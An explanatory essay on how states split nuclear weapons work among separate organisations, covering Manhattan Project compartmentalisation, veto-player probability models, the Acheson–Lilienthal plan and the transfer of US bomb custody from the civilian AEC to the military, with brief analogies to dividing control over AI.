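# Dividing Production, Research and Weapons Work Among Separate Organisations: Dual-Use Programmes and AI

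## The stages of a weapons programme and the kinds of separation

Dual-use technology has both civilian and weapons uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, after changes, enrich it for bombs, and chemistry, biology and computing have similar overlaps. States that build weapons from such technology often split the work among separate organisations. One makes the scarce material, another does the research, and a third, usually military, keeps the finished weapons and their delivery systems.

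The best-known early case of dividing weapons work is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its managers divided work mainly to get it done and to keep it secret. People have since come to hope that division can also prevent anyone from using a weapon alone, because no single office would hold everything the weapon requires. This would limit the concentration of capability, meaning the degree to which one person, organisation or state can use a dangerous capability without anyone else's consent. People now have the same hope for artificial intelligence (AI), where different organisations could hold the chips, the data and the trained models.

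### The stages

Material production means making the scarce physical ingredient of a weapon. This is a toxic chemical for a chemical weapon and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) for a nuclear weapon. Research and design supply the science and the plans, and programmes tend to assign this work to a separate laboratory. Weaponisation turns the ingredient into a usable weapon by making components, assembling them and fitting the weapon to a delivery system. After that, somebody has to take custody of the weapons, and somebody has to operate the aircraft, missiles or submarines that carry them. Custody means physical possession only, and the authority to order the weapons' use may belong to a person who has never been near one.

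The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, ranks producing nuclear material as the most difficult part of making a nuclear weapon and, apart from nuclear tests, the most visible. Every enrichment method used until then required complex, expensive plants. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, one of six proliferation experts questioned by McClatchy News (2025), still named fissile material as the step most people in the field consider hardest.

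The most expensive stage depends on how many weapons a state wants. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) reports a four-year Brookings Institution audit that put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 through 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Plutonium, enriched uranium and other weapon materials accounted for $165.5 billion from 1948 on, about 3 per cent of that total. A brief by Schwartz, which draws on the same audit but adds future clean-up costs to the total, attributes 7 per cent to developing, testing and building warheads and 56 per cent to deploying them on delivery systems. Materials take a much larger share of spending on a first bomb, as in the Manhattan Project, where 84 per cent of the money went to the two sites that made uranium and plutonium. Whoever controls the material in a new programme therefore controls the hardest and most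 expensive step. In a large established arsenal, most of the money goes to the armed services and their suppliers.

### Compartments, separate organisations and independent holders

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker or unit only the information needed for its own task. For example, the owner of a sauce company could protect a secret spice mix by having one worker weigh out half of the spices and a second worker the other half, and telling neither what the other does. Security officials call this rule "need to know". Fraunhofer's *Need To Know*, a collection of official definitions, includes an American version that limits people to the resources their jobs require "but no more". The US standards agency NIST lists a definition of compartments as groupings that control access more finely than grades of secrecy alone can.

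She could instead set up and own two firms, each with its own premises and manager, and have each blend half of the mix. This is organisational separation, which places stages of the work in different bodies that may still answer to the same superior.

Or she could buy half of the mix from a supplier that she does not own, cannot dismiss and cannot compel to deliver. The supplier could then stop production by refusing to deliver. Independent control is this kind of separation, in which each body can refuse and no common superior can overrule that refusal.

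Compartments and subsidiaries keep staff from learning the whole recipe, but they don't protect anyone from the owner, who can ask for both halves at any time. Compartments may even strengthen her position, since she becomes the only person who knows all of it.

A weapons organisation can look separate from government on an organisation chart even though the government controls or supervises its work. *Nuclear Weapons R&D Organizations in Nine Nations* (Medalia, 2010), a survey compiled for Congress, describes the bodies that design nuclear weapons and who oversees them. In Britain at that time, a private company ran the weapons establishment, but the government owned the site, and the Ministry of Defence supplied most of the money and could block the company's actions. France's atomic energy commission belonged to no ministry, but the defence ministry supervised its weapons work and the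 prime minister chaired the committee that set its general programmes.

Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, created a civilian atomic energy commission in 1952 to advise on nuclear policy and carry it out. According to Medalia's survey, Shimon Peres, then director general of the Ministry of Defence, sidelined the commission in 1957 and gave the development of the nuclear centre at Dimona to a weapons authority inside his own ministry. The commission continued to exist but had no means of keeping the work.

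### Why programmes divide the work

The most familiar reason for separating the work is secrecy, since a spy or careless employee in one compartment can give away only the information held there. The same separation also keeps information from people whose job is to ask questions. Schwartz argues that secrecy around the American programme impeded democratic debate for decades and left even some policymakers uninformed. Schwartz also argues that in its earliest years the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads, gave Congress budgets with little or no detailed justification.

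Specialisation matters at least as much. In 1942 the American bomb programme moved from a civilian research office to the Army, largely because, as Medalia notes, the Army could manage the construction of enormous plants. Physicists had no such experience. This kind of division follows from what each organisation is good at, whether or not anyone intends it as a restraint.

Another reason for separation is legal cover. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their nuclear material. In return, they may run peaceful nuclear programmes, which can include enrichment. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that many commercial enrichment plants could make enough material for hundreds of weapons a year if their operators reconfigured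 them. A civilian agency can therefore develop the hardest stage openly and for a lawful purpose, while work with only a military purpose is done elsewhere or postponed. The Office also noted that a state could build up a stockpile under safeguards and then leave the treaty. However, it considered secret production a greater danger than diversion from civilian plants, which was neither the easiest nor the most efficient route to a bomb. Legal cover probably does more to help a state acquire skills and equipment than to hide a bomb programme inside an inspected plant.

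Rivalry also divides programmes, and this can weaken restraint. The American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore competed so hard that, in Schwartz's account, each came to regard the other as the enemy. The Army, Navy and Air Force similarly fought over missions. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for nearly all of the warheads, so the services could request them without paying, which removed a financial restraint on their requests. Former officials told Schwartz's project, or said elsewhere, that the stockpile would have been significantly smaller if the military had paid from the start.

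Some divisions are meant to check power. In 1945 and 1946 Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy, and settled on a civilian commission outside the War Department. This kind of check limits the military. The head of government has authority over both soldiers and civilians, so the check limits that office only if the civilian body can refuse orders from it.

### A model of the veto

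The argument for division as a restraint rests on a simple model in which an actor has a capability only if it controls every necessary input. An actor that lacks the fissile material, the design or the means of delivery does not have a usable nuclear weapon. Anyone who holds one necessary input and can refuse to hand it over therefore has a veto.

Political scientists use a closely related idea for legislatures. In the 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis defined veto players as the individuals or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that change is harder when there are more of them and when their views are further apart. Distance between views also matters for weapons, because five holders who all want the same thing are little more of a check than one.

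Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three organisations each hold a necessary input and each refuses an improper order with probability 0.3. The order succeeds only if all three comply. If they decide independently, this happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so they block the order with probability 0.657. In general, *n* independent holders who each refuse with probability *p* block the order with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

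If all three organisations instead follow the decision of one superior, who refuses with the same probability, the chance of blocking the order is 0.3. Only one decision is being made, so the chance would be the same with ten organisations. Many real cases presumably lie in between. If the three follow a common lead half of the time and decide for themselves otherwise, the chance is about 0.48.

Holders can lose independence even without a common superior. They may rely on the same faulty intelligence, or each may relax on the assumption that another will object. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan examined such effects among guards at nuclear sites and warned that extra security forces can increase the risk they are supposed to reduce. He described three mechanisms: common-mode error (one fault defeats several protections together), social shirking (each guard leaves the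 effort to others) and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel protected). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Shirking alone can remove the benefit calculated above. If sharing responsibility lowers each holder's chance of refusing an improper order from 0.3 to 0.1, three independent holders block the order with probability 0.271, slightly below the 0.3 for one attentive holder.

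Extra checks can still be useful. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the size of a guard force, and that more guards might bring a substantial benefit. Guards also differ from holders of inputs, because a corrupt guard may be able to open a door alone, whereas the holder of one of three inputs cannot build anything with it.

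A veto holder can also block a proper order by mistake or out of self-interest. Suppose each holder refuses a proper order with probability 0.05. The table compares three arrangements, including a form of threshold control, in which at least *k* of *n* holders must agree before an order can go ahead.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of blocking an improper order | Chance of blocking a proper order |
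|---|---|---|
| One superior decides for all three holders | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| Three independent holders, all must agree | 0.657 | 0.143 |
| Three independent holders, any two are enough | 0.216 | 0.007 |

Compared with a single superior, requiring unanimity more than doubles the protection against improper orders but nearly triples the obstruction of proper ones. The two-of-three rule almost never obstructs a proper order, but on these numbers it stops fewer improper ones than a single superior does, because two holders can proceed when the third objects. Whether splitting control among several holders improves protection therefore depends on how many must agree and how readily each would refuse.

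Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence have an obvious reason to dislike the 0.143 figure. Schwartz found that 86 per cent of American nuclear spending went on delivery, defence, targeting and control, including work to ensure that weapons would fire when ordered, but only on a valid order. Checking that an order is valid guards against impostors, but not against bad orders from the person entitled to give them.

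### How long a veto lasts

A refusal stops an actor only until it rebuilds, buys or steals the missing input. The sauce maker whose supplier refuses can hire a chemist to copy the mix, look for another supplier, or bribe someone for the recipe. The refusal delays her for as long as the fastest of these takes. If several suppliers refuse and she replaces their inputs at the same time, the delay lasts until she has replaced the slowest one.

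For nuclear weapons, the time needed to produce the material varies widely. Nicholas Miller, a professor of government at Dartmouth, told McClatchy News that states which acquired the weapons took about ten years on average. His figure covers the whole path to a weapon, so it is only a rough guide to the time needed for the material. Once a country can enrich uranium, it can produce enough for one weapon within months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* A foreign supplier's refusal may therefore delay a state by years if it cannot yet enrich uranium, but by very little if it can.

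A state could shorten the wait further by buying or stealing weapon-usable material. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a state able to import such material outside safeguards would skip the production stage and avoid most of the international technical controls. Experienced designers from an established nuclear power could also speed up a newcomer's work considerably.

Spare capacity inside a programme has the same effect, because rivalry and duplication make each organisation easier to do without. The United States made enriched uranium at three sites and plutonium at two, and had two laboratories designing warheads. A refusal at any one site or laboratory would have slowed the programme without stopping it.

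In any divided programme, it matters who could overrule the division and how quickly a missing part could be replaced. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Nobody can overrule an independent supplier that refuses to sell, but the refusal hardly matters if every competitor sells the same thing. A state laboratory may have to obey the head of government fully and still have room to bargain if its staff would take ten years to replace.

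## 1942–1946: compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were making, while one Army officer, the military engineer Leslie Groves, directed all of it from September 1942 until the end of 1946. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion.

### Sites and contractors

Most of the money went to the plants that made fissile material, and the rest paid for everything else, including the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Army hired companies and universities to do most of the work, at sites far apart.

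| Place | Work | Main operators |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide |
| Hanford, Washington State | Making plutonium | Du Pont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | University of California |
| Chicago, Berkeley and New York | Research on reactors and enrichment | Universities under contract |

When Groves mentioned putting the bomb laboratory beside the uranium plants in Tennessee, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he wanted to direct the laboratory, immediately said no, according to an interview with a former Oak Ridge chemist in the Nuclear Museum's collection.

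Popular histories focus on the physicists at Los Alamos. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves considered their work crucial but saw it as one of many essential components of the project. Groves applied the same rule of secrecy to every component.

### Groves's rule

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes Groves calling compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also thought the need-to-know rule made people more efficient because it kept them working on their own tasks rather than on whatever interested them.

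The project's regulations also told managers to organise staff into small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work.

Before the Army took over the project, the civilian research office running it had applied such rules mainly to laboratories. The Army extended them to factories and suppliers. Officials divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could learn much from them. They told manufacturers to make and assemble equipment in different places, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one of the uranium plants, they gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. Bill Wilcox, a chemist Tennessee Eastman hired for that plant in 1943, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that staff could refer to uranium only by a codename,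 "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

Compartmentalisation also applied between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the reactor research in Chicago, to settle what information their laboratories could exchange. They agreed to share only what would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors and the timetable. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Anyone who needed an exchange outside such an agreement had to ask Groves or his district engineer.

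### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings and other exchanges at Los Alamos because he thought them essential for solving difficult problems. Events in 1944 supported his view. A group under the physicist Emilio Segrè found that the bomb design then planned for plutonium would not work with plutonium made in the reactors, which meant that about half of the project's effort might have been useless for the war. The laboratory had to reorganise around a different design, drawing on people from several specialities who could hardly have helped without knowing what had gone wrong.

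Security at Los Alamos therefore depended more on isolating the site than on restricting what its scientists could tell each other. The site was remote and under military administration, and censors read the mail. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, describes in *Los Alamos From Below* how staff "volunteered" to leave their letters unsealed. This arrangement let the designers pool what they knew, but it also let a disloyal scientist on the site learn a great deal.

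### The hazard at Oak Ridge

The best-documented danger caused by compartmentalisation was at Oak Ridge. If too much enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction that releases enough radiation to kill people nearby. This takes much less uranium in a water solution than in dry form, but the plant staff who handled the solutions did not know that.

In Feynman's account, the discovery was an accident. Oak Ridge staff had trouble measuring how enriched their samples were, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. Segrè asked to go and watch them, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. Once admitted, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched solution the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and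 had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material, but they did not know that much less uranium could sustain a chain reaction in water.

Two groups at Los Alamos then calculated safe quantities, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain them. A colonel there wanted him to hand over the safety rules without the physics. Oppenheimer had told Feynman how to answer, and he replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff at Oak Ridge fully understood the danger. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

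Segrè remembered the beginning differently. He said Oppenheimer sent him and a colleague, Richard Dodson, specifically to look for this hazard, and they found and corrected several dangerous spots. Both men told the story decades later, and the details may have shifted. They agree that compartmentalisation was the cause, and Segrè said it was why the local chemists had not considered the danger.

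Any need-to-know rule can fail if the person deciding what each worker needs to know does not understand both the work and the risks. At Oak Ridge, the workers who handled the uranium did not understand chain reactions, and the people who did had not seen how the plant handled it. The officers who kept the two groups apart did not know enough about chain reactions or the plant's work to see the problem.

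### Did the rule slow the work?

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who first urged the government to study the bomb, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the project by eighteen months. He said scientists had not put two and two together and realised that enough uranium could be enriched for bombs, because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

This was one critic's estimate, and if he was right, most of the delay happened before Groves took over. President Roosevelt had approved a plan to build production plants by June 1942, so the programme's leaders already understood the point by then. But the civilian committees had also required strict compartmentalisation since 1940, and at least one incident from that period fits Szilard's complaint. In August 1941 the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant found that key American scientists had never seen a British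 study that judged the bomb feasible. The head of the American uranium committee had locked it in a safe.

Feynman writes in his memoir that, on a visit to Chicago before Los Alamos opened, he solved in half an hour a problem that a group there had been working on for three months. He also describes later taking over a team of young Army recruits who ran calculations on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the team then completed nine problems in three months. The explanation does not account for all of this ninefold increase in rate, because Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the team also began to run several problems at once. Still, he credits the recruits with inventing many of the improvements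 once they knew what they were working on.

The physicist Edward Condon quit Los Alamos after a month, comparing compartmentalisation to working "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton proposed exempting more senior people from the rule. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought that the existing restrictions already made efficient work impossible, and soon found that the Americans were also using them as an excuse to withhold information from the British. James Franck, a physicist who disliked the rule, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had had to be strict, but said that this had wasted the country's talent and time.

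Groves's claim that compartmentalisation improved efficiency is hard to reconcile with these cases. It may have been true of production workers, whose tasks did not change from day to day, but compartmentalisation harmed research and made unfamiliar dangers harder to recognise.

### Leaks and spies

The project's official history records more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance. The National Counterintelligence Center says investigators found about one hundred espionage cases. The most serious involved the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

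Security agents caught some of the espionage during the war. At Berkeley, they learned by February 1943 that employees were passing information to the Soviet consulate through members of the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, the FBI learned in April 1944 of a Soviet agent with an engineering background who had already obtained considerable technical information. One of his dismissed contacts, a reserve officer, took highly classified papers to a posting in northern Canada, where officials found them in his baggage.

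The agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until late summer 1945, after the war had ended. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, came with the British mission and worked among the theorists. He gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb and kept passing information until his arrest in 1950. Feynman, who lived in the same dormitory, once borrowed the car Fuchs used to take secrets to Santa Fe. Another spy, David Greenglass, was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist in the laboratory's workshops. He could see parts and overhear talk there but had no overview of the physics.

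Two more spies, Theodore Hall and George Koval, became widely known only decades later. Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he began spying, did experiments for the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. Koval, an Army technician, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and then at another production site in Dayton, Ohio. His job gave him a reason to visit many parts of a plant where ordinary workers saw only their own section.

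How much compartments protected the project therefore depended on the spy's job. They limited what Greenglass could give away but did little against Fuchs, who needed to understand the bomb to help design it. A rule strict enough to stop him from spying would also have stopped his work. After the discovery at Oak Ridge, the plants clearly needed people like Koval, who looked for hazards across compartments, but such people are unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

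### Groves's office

Groves kept command in one place while dividing information as finely as he could. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he said his basic principle was always to keep authority and responsibility together. At first he was responsible only for the plants that made the material. Within months he also took over the research, by letting the civilian office's contracts run out and replacing them with Army ones. He noted that some of those involved did not seem to know when control had changed hands. By 1945 he oversaw material production, research, weaponisation and planning for use, and was selecting target cities and preparing the bombing orders, subject to approval by the Army's chief of staff and the secretary of war.

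Groves also controlled the security system. According to the Nuclear Museum, his intelligence and surveillance units worked outside regular military channels and reported directly to him, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party and suggested replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for security would have approved it.

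The decision to use the bomb belonged to the president, but Groves's superiors depended on Groves for much of what they knew about the project. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled seeing no reason to tell one superior that a crucial part of a uranium plant was not working. He added that nobody in that position should have let him go "freewheeling". He also said he would not have told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, "anything about what really counted".

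Congress knew far less, and by the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than almost any member did. Groves's rule gave members no access by virtue of their office. The War Department paid for the project from its general funds until the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 financial year. Officials then briefed the party leaders in each house, who helped keep the project secret from nearly all their colleagues. In early 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman, heard rumours of waste, and the department promised him a visit only after he threatened to oppose the funding.

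Compartments also made refusal less likely. In the veto model described earlier, people who hold a necessary input can stop an improper order only if they recognise it as improper. Most workers at Oak Ridge could not have objected to making a bomb, because they did not know they were making one. Many of the scientists who tried to influence how the government would use the weapon in 1945 came from the Chicago laboratory, where people understood the purpose of the work. They could argue, but they had nothing left to withhold, because the plants were already delivering the material to Los Alamos.

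The compartments restricted what workers knew but concentrated knowledge and authority in Groves's office. Anyone who took over that office would have taken over the whole programme, as a civilian commission did in January 1947.

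## 1946–1967: civilian custody of American bombs

In March 1946, while Congress was still debating who should take over the wartime bomb programme, five State Department consultants proposed that no country should own the most dangerous parts of such a programme. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal dam and electricity agency, chaired the group, which included Oppenheimer. They reported to a committee that included Groves and was chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, failed at the United Nations. Congress meanwhile gave America's bombs to a civilian agency, and the armed services gradually regained custody of them over the next twenty years.

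### An international owner

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspectors alone could not stop nations from making bombs. A peaceful plant and a weapons plant could look the same, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. Rival nations would have reasons to cheat, and an agency that only policed them would soon know less about the technology than the people it inspected.

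The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed dividing nuclear activities by danger. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of three problems, or could do so after small changes: obtaining the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or making that material into weapons. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. So were enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on nuclear explosives. Safe activities included small research reactors, the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and, with some supervision, certain power reactors.

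A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run everything on the dangerous list. Nations and companies could do the rest, often under licence. Opening a uranium mine without the Authority would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore.

The plan put every stage of weapons work under one organisation, so it needed some protection against a state seizing the Authority's property. The consultants did not expect any United Nations guard force to be strong enough to prevent this, and wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations in a rough balance. A seizure would then be an open warning to other nations, which would have similar plants on their own territory to use in response. Some proposals for spreading AI data centres among states rely on the same idea.

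The arrangement gives nobody a veto. A state that seizes a plant keeps it and loses only its head start. A nation with no plant, and no ally that has one, is warned of a seizure but has no means to respond. Each host also acquires a working plant that it might otherwise need years to build.

### Could fissile material be made safe?

The licensed power reactors depended on "denaturing", mixing fissile material with another form of the same element so that it would still work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues wrote that no method then known could make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the additive. They admitted that removal was possible, and estimated that a state which diverted one power reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

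Press reports and public discussion made denaturing sound more reliable than that, so Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to clear up the confusion. In their statement, which the State Department released in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take some months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even one year without reasonable assurance that nobody had such a plant. They added that some denatured materials could still be used in a bomb, though a much less effective one. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, both members of the original board, signed the statement.

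Denaturing could therefore delay a state but not make its material permanently unusable. The delay also depended on inspectors finding hidden separation plants, which was part of the work the plan was meant to spare them.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. The Nuclear Museum, introducing Acheson's letter of transmittal in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), notes that Baruch amended the terms and the Soviet Union rejected the result. He kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The original consultants had relied on warning and balance, and had left the response to a seizure largely to the other nations.

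Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June 1946 by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, with controls to follow. The Americans would have had to disarm before they could check on anyone else. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the Americans were still armed.

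Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder, because the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations of 1946. But the original plan might well have failed too, because it already contained the dispute over timing. Acheson's committee had pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the new authority started work, and had left the date to American policy.

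### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

No international body was likely to take ownership of the bombs, so they went to a domestic agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act created the AEC under five full-time civilian commissioners and made it responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping atomic weapons. The Army handed over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946.

The main source for what followed is the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a classified history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) that the government later released with many figures and place names removed. It records that Congress soundly defeated an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the Commission's board. The military still had a committee to represent it, and the Act reserved one post, head of the AEC's weapons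 division, for an officer.

The services had no right to take a bomb and had to ask the president, who could order the Commission to deliver weapons or fissile material to them if he thought national defence required it. The Commission could not refuse such an order, so the Act made it a separate organisation without giving it independent control of the weapons. The same clause later allowed presidents to move almost the whole stockpile into military hands without asking Congress to change the principle of the law.

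### Truman's refusal, 1948

The early stockpile was held in custody as parts. When Lilienthal, by then the AEC's chairman, briefed Truman in April 1947, there were about 13 weapons, a number that shocked Truman. None of them was assembled, and there were no competent teams to assemble them.

The services first argued that they needed custody to act quickly. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs unless they had "actual custody" of them. Officers later added that soldiers had to handle and repair a weapon in peacetime if they were to rely on it in war, and that splitting responsibility between two organisations could cause failures through simple confusion. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the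 military to maintain. He also thought that regular inspection by skilled civilians would lead to better designs.

The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 made custody of the bombs an urgent question. Truman ordered B-29 bombers to Europe while the bombs stayed in the United States under civilian guard. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, formally asked him to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and said publicly three days later that custody belonged with the civil authorities. In his written reply he cited public policy, the connection between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation. Forrestal recalled Truman saying that they might reconsider the question after the autumn elections.

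The refusal kept legal custody with the AEC, but soldiers were already taking over the daily work. By 1950 one permanent storage site had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. The Commission had too few staff to do this work alone and did not plan to hire more. Bradbury's technical objection had largely disappeared, leaving the principle that a civilian should hold the weapon.

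### The capsules leave, 1950–1953

The bombs of this period came in two parts, a large non-nuclear assembly and a removable capsule of fissile material, without which the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. This allowed a compromise on custody when the Korean War began in 1950. Truman let the services place non-nuclear assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States. Storing the assemblies abroad saved time because they were bulky and transport aircraft were scarce.

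In 1951 Truman released some capsules as well. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, telephoned the White House after finding out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a small number. Truman had already decided to agree when he met Dean on 6 April. The capsules went to Guam in late June in the custody of the Air Force, whose chief of staff acted as the president's personal representative. The Commission had expected a say in such a decision. At least one of its members already regarded AEC custody as "an empty concept".

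In September 1952 Truman accepted a general rule that the Defense Department should hold all weapons stored abroad and as many at home as readiness required, while the AEC kept the rest. In June 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, authorised the deployment of capsules to match the assemblies already deployed, at sea and in places where the United States could decide alone. That year the AEC and the Defense Department also agreed how to divide the work of developing and producing weapons, with the AEC keeping the laboratories and factories.

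Military leaders did not always push for custody. In 1951 the Joint Chiefs had turned down a proposal to give them capsules in these same numbers, calling it untimely. They did not yet think readiness required it.

### Dispersal under Eisenhower

The stockpile grew from 438 weapons in 1951 to 12,305 in 1959. Planners expected to use most of the weapons in the first few days of a war, when there might be no time to collect them from central depots. They also feared that a surprise attack could destroy weapons stored together. On 1 December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to spread weapons among bases at home and abroad. Over the whole Cold War, American nuclear bombs went to 27 countries and territories, according to the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999).

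| Date | Decision | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses a transfer | None, apart from short exercises |
| April 1951 | Truman releases capsules for Guam | A small number |
| December 1954 | Eisenhower approves wide dispersal | About 19 per cent of nuclear components authorised, 40 per cent planned for July 1955 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers all dispersed weapons | About 82 per cent of the stockpile |
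| Mid-1960s | Dispersal plan leaves 1,800 weapons with the AEC | About 94 per cent |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers the remainder | All finished weapons |

In August 1955 Eisenhower decided to keep weapons with yields above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, in AEC custody even at military bases. The Commission posted small detachments to guard them, and nobody could insert a capsule without the approval and presence of an AEC custodian.

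The services found this unworkable within months. A bomber that had to leave a threatened base before the president released the weapons could carry the bomb but not the capsule, and would have to land again before it could attack. An enemy who spotted a civilian living aboard a warship, even a disguised one, might also work out what the ship was carrying. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson wrote in April 1956 that the double arrangement served no real purpose.

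Two changes in 1956 removed most of the practical effect of civilian custody. After a practice alert exposed serious delays, Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military in a defence emergency, which certain senior commanders could declare themselves. Notice of the declaration would reach the AEC's custodians through military channels. The AEC also began to appoint military officers as its custodians, first on ships and aircraft and, from February 1957, at every base with high-yield weapons. A ship's captain could therefore be responsible to the AEC for preventing misuse of the weapons aboard his own ship.

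In the same year, Eisenhower gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. A commander defending against an air attack then needed neither a civilian custodian nor a new order from the president to use them.

In February 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower transferred all the dispersed weapons, including the largest, to the Defense Department. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept only a reserve, and in 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving that up. He argued that guarding it duplicated the Defense Department's work, and that a transfer would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed on 10 February 1967, and the two agencies signed the new arrangements in March.

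### A check or a delay?

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the guardians*, uses the custody dispute to study how civilians control nuclear operations. He traces to the 1946 Act what he calls assertive control, in which civilians keep a direct hold on the weapons rather than simply trusting officers to follow orders. Civilian custody was a real check in 1948 because no officer could have used a bomb without first obtaining one from the AEC, by order or by force. Each later transfer needed a presidential signature.

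The Pentagon's custody history presents the same events as the gradual removal of an obstacle. By 1967 warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for decisions had fallen from hours to minutes. The history concludes that AEC custody of those warheads would have seriously weakened deterrence. The Pentagon had won the argument over custody and was defending its own position, but newer weapons did have their fissile material sealed inside, so civilians could no longer store it separately in a removable capsule.

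Each account fits a different period. Until about 1951, civilian custody physically prevented the military from acting alone. From 1956 it prevented very little, because a commander could trigger the transfer and a military officer often held the weapon for the AEC. The readiness argument was strongest for missiles and alert bombers and much weaker for the reserve, which the AEC gave up mainly because guarding it seemed pointless.

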